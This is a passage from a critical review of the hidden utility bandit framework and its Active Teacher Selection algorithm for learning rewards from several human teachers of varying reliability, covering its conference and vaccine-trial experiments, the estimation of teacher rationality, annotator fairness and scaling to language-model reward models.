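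ATS earned the highest average discounted reward. It asked fewer questions than the naive versions at the start but kept asking occasionally throughout. It chose the best conference about as often as the naive versions with 100 and 200 steps of exploration, and by the end it estimated the utilities most accurately. The paper plots most of these results without giving the numbers.

The paper reports that ATS and the naive versions chose the best conference about three times as often as Random and twice as often as Random Arms. Random should choose it one time in six and Random Arms one time in three, which implies a rate between 50% and 67% for ATS and the naive versions. So the algorithms "identify" the best conference on average, but they often recommend another one.

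The reward comparison with naive inference is less impressive than it looks, because a discount factor of 0.99 heavily penalizes long exploration. The first 50 steps carry 39% of the total weight, the first 100 carry 63%, and the first 200 carry 87%. During that time, the naive method spends half its steps on questions and half on random conferences. The table shows how much reward this would lose in the original example if the naive method always chose ICLR afterwards.

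| Strategy | Expected discounted total |
|---|---|
| ICLR every day | 660 |
| A random conference every day | 513 |
| Naive inference, 50 steps of exploration | 501 |
| Naive inference, 100 steps | 404 |
| Naive inference, 200 steps | 311 |

Even with perfect learning, all three naive versions would get less total reward here than a system that always recommends conferences at random. The totals would differ across the 20 problems, but Random Arms is probably harder to beat on reward than the naive versions. ATS did beat Random Arms, which is better evidence that asking questions increased its total reward.

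ATS's more accurate utility estimates also need explaining, since Professor 3 reveals only the order of the three types and Professor 2 is too noisy to measure the gaps between them. Learning the order still halves the expected squared error if the three utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their range. Professor 3 can reveal the order in 4.5 random questions on average. ATS most likely did well by asking Professor 3, so the experiment doesn't test the idea that a noisy teacher can be more informative.

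### A baseline that works too well

The naive method's success at finding the best conference is hard to reconcile with its description. In the paper's description of the experiment, every question goes to Professor 2, so 200 steps of exploration allow 33 answers per pair. The printed algorithm instead sends each question to a random professor, which leaves about 11 answers per pair from Professor 2.

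Neither 11 nor 33 answers is enough to rank the papers. Even on the example's widest gap, 8 against 1, Professor 2 prefers the better type only 51.75% of the time. A majority of 11 answers would be right about 55% of the time, and a majority of 33 about 58%. According to the naive method's formula for the example, the method should choose ICLR in roughly 37% to 40% of runs, compared with 33% for guessing. The reported rate is at least 50%.

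If the algorithm is run as printed with 50 steps of exploration, then in about one run in six Professor 2 would never see one of the three pairs, and the method would have no data to estimate that pair's gap.

Freedman and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The code might use other professors' answers or a different $\beta$, but readers can't follow the link to check because part of it is still redacted in the published paper.

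This matters most for the claim that deciding when to ask, as ATS does, is better than following a fixed schedule. If the naive method really did rely on Professor 2, ATS had both flexible timing and access to a far better teacher, and we can't tell from the comparison how much each one helped. The same problem affects the claim that ATS learns more accurate utilities than the naive method, where ATS also had the advantage of being able to keep learning for all 1,000 steps. A fairer baseline would ask Professor 3 five or ten questions and then start recommending conferences. ATS might still win, but probably by much less.

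### Choosing the teacher or taking a random one

Comparing specific and general selection avoids these problems because both versions use ATS and neither depends on naive inference. Specific selection earned more reward throughout. With general selection, ATS recommended all three conferences about equally often and typically failed to find the best one.

The pool of professors favors this result. One professor is nearly perfect and free to ask, while the other two are almost useless, so the agent's best choice is obvious. If all three had the same $\beta$ and price, choosing between them would bring no benefit.

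Even so, general selection did worse than the pool alone would explain. A random professor is Professor 3 a third of the time, so an agent that knows who answered needs three questions on average to reach that professor. In the earlier case with two possible sets of utilities, the extra questions would lower the expected total only from 624 to about 611. If the agent doesn't know who answered, about two answers in three are still right, and about twenty questions would identify the correct set 94% of the time.

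The paper doesn't specify which of these applies, or what answer probabilities the agent assumes when it asks a random teacher. The failure may come partly from the planner or from the model of the "ask" action. It is also odd that ATS failed when a third of its answers came from Professor 3, while the naive method reportedly succeeded with Professor 2 alone. It is easy to believe that choosing a specific teacher works better in this pool, but harder to trust the size of the advantage.

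### When questions cost money

In a further test on the same 20 problems, Freedman and colleagues charged 1, 2 and 3 units per question to Professors 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and scaled all three prices together. As prices rose, ATS asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference, and earned slightly less total reward.

A small fall makes sense when a few good answers are enough. In the case with two possible sets of utilities, asking Professor 3 raises the expected total from 490 to 624, so one question is worth asking if its query cost is below about 134. The test shows that ATS responds sensibly to the overall level of query costs. It shows little about how ATS trades accuracy against cost, because the professors with lower query costs give nearly useless answers in this problem.

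## The vaccine case and the model's assumptions

Freedman and colleagues also apply the HUB to a COVID-19 vaccine trial, in what they call a proof of concept. The arms are vaccines, the items are symptoms, and the teachers are medical tests instead of people. The experiment uses some real data, and ATS performed worse in it than in the conference experiment.

### The simulated trial

At each step the system can give a patient Vaccine A, Vaccine B or no vaccine, and see whether the patient has no symptoms, a cough or a fever. Each outcome has a hidden utility, which is lower for symptoms that are more likely to indicate COVID-19.

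| Option | No symptoms (8) | Cough (3) | Fever (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Vaccine B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.75 |
| No vaccine | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

Instead of treating a patient, the system can run a symptom survey, an antigen test or an RT-PCR test, which looks for the virus's genetic material. The survey is the cheapest and least accurate, and RT-PCR is the most expensive and most accurate.

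Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, Random Arms, the baseline that picks an option at random and never tests, earned slightly more than ATS. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it did so by avoiding high testing costs. They add that it never learned which vaccine was best, whereas ATS identified Vaccine A. The naive methods also identified it, but ran too many tests. The paper therefore concludes that only ATS met both goals, finding the best vaccine and keeping infections down during the trial.

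But the objective of a HUB is reward, and ATS earned less of it than a strategy that learns nothing. Identifying the best vaccine is a sensible second goal, because doctors would go on to give that vaccine to many more people, but ATS doesn't plan for this goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 500 carry less than 1% of the total weight. A factor closer to 1, or a bonus for the right final choice, would have made identification part of the objective.

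Testing lowers utility in this simulation mainly because a patient goes untreated during that step. Choosing an option at random earns 6.1 on average, while a step spent testing earns nothing. Knowing the best option adds only about 1.4 per step, so it takes more than four steps of better choices to make up for one test. The test with the largest penalty subtracts only another 0.31. A step of testing scores lower than a patient with a fever, which earns 0.5. In a real trial, doctors can vaccinate one person and test another on the same day.

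Even at this price, some testing should be worthwhile. Vaccine A is the best option whenever having no symptoms is the best outcome, whatever the exact utilities. A simple plan would be to run RT-PCR tests until it is clear that having no symptoms is the best outcome, give each option to 20 patients, and then stick with the option that left the most patients healthy. The table compares this plan with the alternatives. The paper doesn't report these totals; they are calculated from the paper's inputs and a discount factor of 0.99.

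| Strategy | Expected discounted total |
|---|---|
| Vaccine A at every step | 750 |
| The simple plan | about 660 |
| Random Arms | 608 |
| Naive inference with 50 steps of exploration, then always Vaccine A | about 570 |

ATS earned less than Random Arms, so it fell well short of what a fixed plan could achieve. The most likely cause is the planner. This problem has five times as many states as the conference problem, and Freedman and colleagues say it is harder to solve.

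### The inputs

Freedman and colleagues price the survey at \$1.20, the antigen test at \$42 and the RT-PCR test at \$62. They say they multiplied these prices by 0.05, but the costs they list, 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31, match a factor of 0.005. Adding the forgone treatment to the listed costs gives a total of 6.09 for a survey and 6.39 for an RT-PCR test. The RT-PCR test's price is about fifty times the survey's, but its total cost is only 5% higher, so the case hardly tests how ATS trades accuracy against cost.

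The β values have a larger problem. Freedman and colleagues derive them from each test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects. For RT-PCR they use a sensitivity of 92.7% and list β as $\ln(0.927/0.073) = 2.54$. That would be correct if the two outcomes differed in utility by 1, but in this problem the best and worst outcomes differ by 7.5, and under the paper's theorem the logarithm must be divided by that difference.

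| Test | Sensitivity implied by the listed β | Listed β | Resulting accuracy, no symptoms against fever | β for a gap of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 59% | 0.36 | 94% | 0.048 |
| Antigen | 79% | 1.32 | 99.995% | 0.18 |
| RT-PCR | 92.7% | 2.54 | practically 100% | 0.34 |

So a survey that should be little better than a coin flip becomes a good test, and the other two become nearly perfect.

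The RT-PCR figure is real but favorable to the test. Binny, Priest and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity of Reverse Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction Tests*, estimated from New Zealand data that sensitivity peaks at 92.7% four to five days after infection and stays above 88% until day 14. The survey figure is harder to trace. Freedman and colleagues cite Rufino, Baquero and colleagues (2023), in *Using survey data to estimate the impact of the omicron variant*, who compare five ways of classifying survey responses. The sensitivities of these classifiers are in a supplement, not the main article, and the HUB paper doesn't specify which classifier it used.

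Sensitivity alone is also the wrong quantity to use, because it ignores false alarms. A test that always came back positive would have a sensitivity of 100%, but doctors couldn't use it to distinguish infected people from healthy ones. If doctors tested one infected and one healthy person and flipped a coin when the results matched, their chance of identifying the healthy one would be the average of the test's sensitivity and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative.

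The model also differs from a real trial in how its tests work. A question in a HUB compares two items, so a simulated test indicates whether, say, a cough is better than a fever, whereas a real test examines one person. The simulated tests never examine the patients who received the vaccine, so they give no direct evidence that it prevented an infection.

### Estimating β

A HUB agent takes every β as given, so it would never discover an error like the one in the vaccine case. Freedman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that β is known, and they offer a way to estimate it. Take a pair in which item $j$ is better than item $i$, and let $P$ be the probability that the teacher prefers the worse item, $i$. Then

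$$\hat\beta = \ln\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right) = \beta\,\big(U(j) - U(i)\big).$$

Dividing by the utility gap gives β. If nobody knows the gap, the estimates are still proportional to the true β values, as long as every teacher answers questions about the same pair.

Proportional estimates of β are enough to rank the arms. Doubling every β and halving every gap would change neither the answer probabilities nor which arm is best. But to decide whether a question is worth its query cost, the agent needs the gaps in the same units as the cost. The method also requires someone to know which item in the chosen pair is better, and it gives an infinite estimate of β for a teacher who never errs on that pair.

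Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1. The agent took random actions for 1,000 steps, estimated both values, and rescaled them so that the larger was 1. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061, which they describe as accurate. The square root of 0.061 is about 0.25, a large error when one of the true values is 0.01. An agent that estimated that teacher's β as 0.26 would expect them to be right 86% of the time on a gap of 7, rather than 52%, and so would put far too much trust in nearly random answers.

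Real data can supply these estimates if they record who gave each answer. Liu and colleagues, in their work on dual active learning, assume known β values in the theory but estimate them in practice from PRISM, a dataset that identifies its annotators. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) treats rationality as an unknown function of facts about the teacher. The function can be zero, for teachers who know nothing about the subject, or negative, for teachers who deliberately prefer the worse answer.

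### Errors that don't follow the formula

Even a correct β helps only if the teacher's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. This assumption is especially important for an agent that infers utility gaps from error rates, because it will wrongly treat errors with any other cause as evidence about the gaps.

In the earlier case, Application papers are worth 6 and ICML is slightly better than ICLR. Suppose a professor with a β of 1.3 compares the papers but also clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, however obvious the choice. Even with unlimited answers from this professor, spread evenly over the three pairs, a learner that fits the Boltzmann formula will estimate the gap between Application and Benchmark at 0.8 and between Benchmark and Theory at 1.9. The true gaps are 1 and 4. The wrong clicks shrink the large gap much more than the small one, enough to make the learner recommend ICLR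 instead of ICML.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that a small error in the model of the human, if an adversary chooses it, can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The HUB paper cites this work as evidence that reward learning is highly sensitive to such errors. But the 2022 paper also gives conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

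The HUB could accommodate other kinds of error fairly easily, because the planner only needs the probability of each answer in each state. A programmer could add a rate of wrong clicks to the formula and leave the rest of ATS unchanged. Finding out which formula fits real people is harder. In a talk summarized by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection*, 2024), Freedman listed misspecified models of human preferences among the problems that RLHF still has to solve.

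### Expertise that depends on the question

The same talk covered what Freedman calls the expertise problem, which Oliver Daniels-Koch and Freedman had described in *The Expertise Problem* (2022). How far to trust an answer depends on who gave it and on how much that person knows about the particular question. The HUB leaves out this question-specific knowledge, since each teacher has the same β for every question.

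Binny and colleagues found that, after the peak, RT-PCR sensitivity fell faster in vaccinated people than in unvaccinated people. In a real trial, a test that misses more infections among the vaccinated would make the vaccine look better than it is. A single β for RT-PCR can't represent this difference in sensitivity.

The model could easily give each teacher a separate β for each pair of items, because the answer probabilities already depend on the pair. But a HUB agent can't choose the question. If there were three specialists, each perfect on one of the three pairs of papers and guessing on the other two, a random question would fall within the chosen specialist's pair only a third of the time. An agent that could match questions to specialists would get a useful answer every time.

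Liu and colleagues name the HUB when they raise this objection, and their method matches questions to teachers. Researchers who study labeling have also worked on this matching problem for years. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes several methods that first select the most useful question and then the annotator likely to do best on it. The paper itself proposes a recommender system that accounts for mood and fatigue, which would make a teacher's accuracy vary over time as well as by topic.

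### Teachers with different values

All the teachers in a HUB share one utility function, so any disagreement between them must be error. Pooling their answers can still mislead a learner. If half the teachers guess and half are practically perfect, the pool prefers the better paper 75% of the time on every pair. A single Boltzmann teacher can't reproduce this pattern. If that teacher were right 75% of the time on Application against Benchmark and on Benchmark against Theory, the two utility gaps would add up, and the teacher would be right 90% of the time on Application against Theory. Freedman and colleagues cite a general proof of this point from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025). The proof supports their decision to model teachers separately.

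Modeling teachers separately doesn't help when people want different things. Suppose most professors value Application papers at 8 and Theory papers at 1, and one professor has the opposite values and a β of 0.5. This professor will choose Theory over Application 97% of the time. If the agent assumes Application is better, the estimation formula gives a β of −0.5. The HUB doesn't allow a negative β, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* would class the professor as a non-expert or an adversary, even though the professor is competent and sincere and only disagrees with the others about which papers are better.

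Freedman and colleagues exclude such cases on purpose. They regard how to combine conflicting values as an open problem in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They point to Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) for a method that explicitly represents different stakeholders' values when filtering an AI system's output.

Whether exclusion is reasonable depends on why a developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. ATS suits gathering evidence about facts, where it makes sense to favor people with relevant expertise. It could also suit extending the designers' judgments, with the designers' preferences as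 the shared utility function.

In Coyne's account, annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population. An agent that picks the most informative people removes that basis for authority, however well it chooses. General selection, the version of ATS that picks a teacher at random and did badly in the conference experiment, comes closer to what authority requires. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing the process for each one. For example, a developer could choose experts to check whether a medical answer is correct and a representative panel to decide how blunt it should be.

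*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) similarly concludes that, because subjective tasks may have no single correct label, a method for choosing annotators has to consider whether to ask someone who represents a minority.

### Who gets asked

Freedman and colleagues warn that β estimates could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. If the estimates are biased, the system will ask some groups too rarely and may lose important perspectives. Query costs could have the same effect if some experts charge more because they belong to privileged groups. The researchers propose fairness constraints on how the system distributes its questions, and audits of the β estimates for demographic bias.

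A quota is the easier remedy to apply. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* describes drawing annotators from a probability distribution, which a developer can set so that everyone gets a fair share of the work. The same method could guarantee each group a share of the questions. It would also keep producing the data needed to correct a bad estimate. Otherwise, the system would collect that data slowly or not at all.

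Audits have the same problem as the dissenting professor example. An audit can show that one group has lower β estimates, but not whether its members make more mistakes or want different things. Estimating β only from questions with verifiable answers would help, although people who are reliable on those questions may not be reliable on others.

Developers already make cruder versions of these choices when they decide who may label data. Coyne reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT team screened labelers by their agreement with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Coyne therefore classes the project as an extension of the designers' judgments. Anthropic's early RLHF team didn't filter by agreement but did ban a few workers for very poor work. Jha found in 2026 that crowdworkers and experts differ systematically, which suggests that decisions like these affect what a reward model learns.

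### Reward models too large for a table

ATS stores a probability for every combination of utilities and arm distributions. That works for three types of paper but not for a language model. According to Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA represents a prompt and its answer as 4,096 numbers. A simple reward model gives each of these numbers a weight. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be $2^{4096}$, or about $10^{1233}$, possible reward functions.

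Freedman and colleagues suggest replacing the table with an approximate belief over the reward model's parameters. One option is a Laplace approximation, which puts a bell curve around the best-fitting parameters. Another is an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models whose disagreement measures uncertainty. They call this a significant engineering challenge but expect the general framework to carry over directly. They acknowledge that they chose problems where learning the utilities is harder than acting on them, whereas both are difficult when training a language model.

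Parts of the framework already work at larger scale. Liu and colleagues' dual active learning method keeps the language model's representation fixed and learns only the weights, so it needs no table. They have run it on several sets of human preferences about chatbot answers, but it doesn't decide when to stop asking and start acting.

Freedman and colleagues also hope that the HUB can inform simpler rules. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives one for a narrower problem, evaluating an AI model on a fixed budget with a mix of cheap and expensive ratings. The best share of expensive ratings can range from 0 to 1, depending on the cost ratio. Selecting which questions get an expensive rating beats choosing them at random only if the cheap rater is much less accurate on some questions than on others.

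Approximate beliefs have not yet been shown to work well with real human answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests a method that uses uncertainty about a neural reward model to choose which comparisons to request. With simulated teachers who never erred, it matched or beat the alternatives on most of 12 control tasks. With labels from real crowdworkers, none of the methods tested learned the reward well, and none did better by choosing its comparisons than by requesting them at random. The method assumes a single annotator, and the paper leaves extending it to several for future work.
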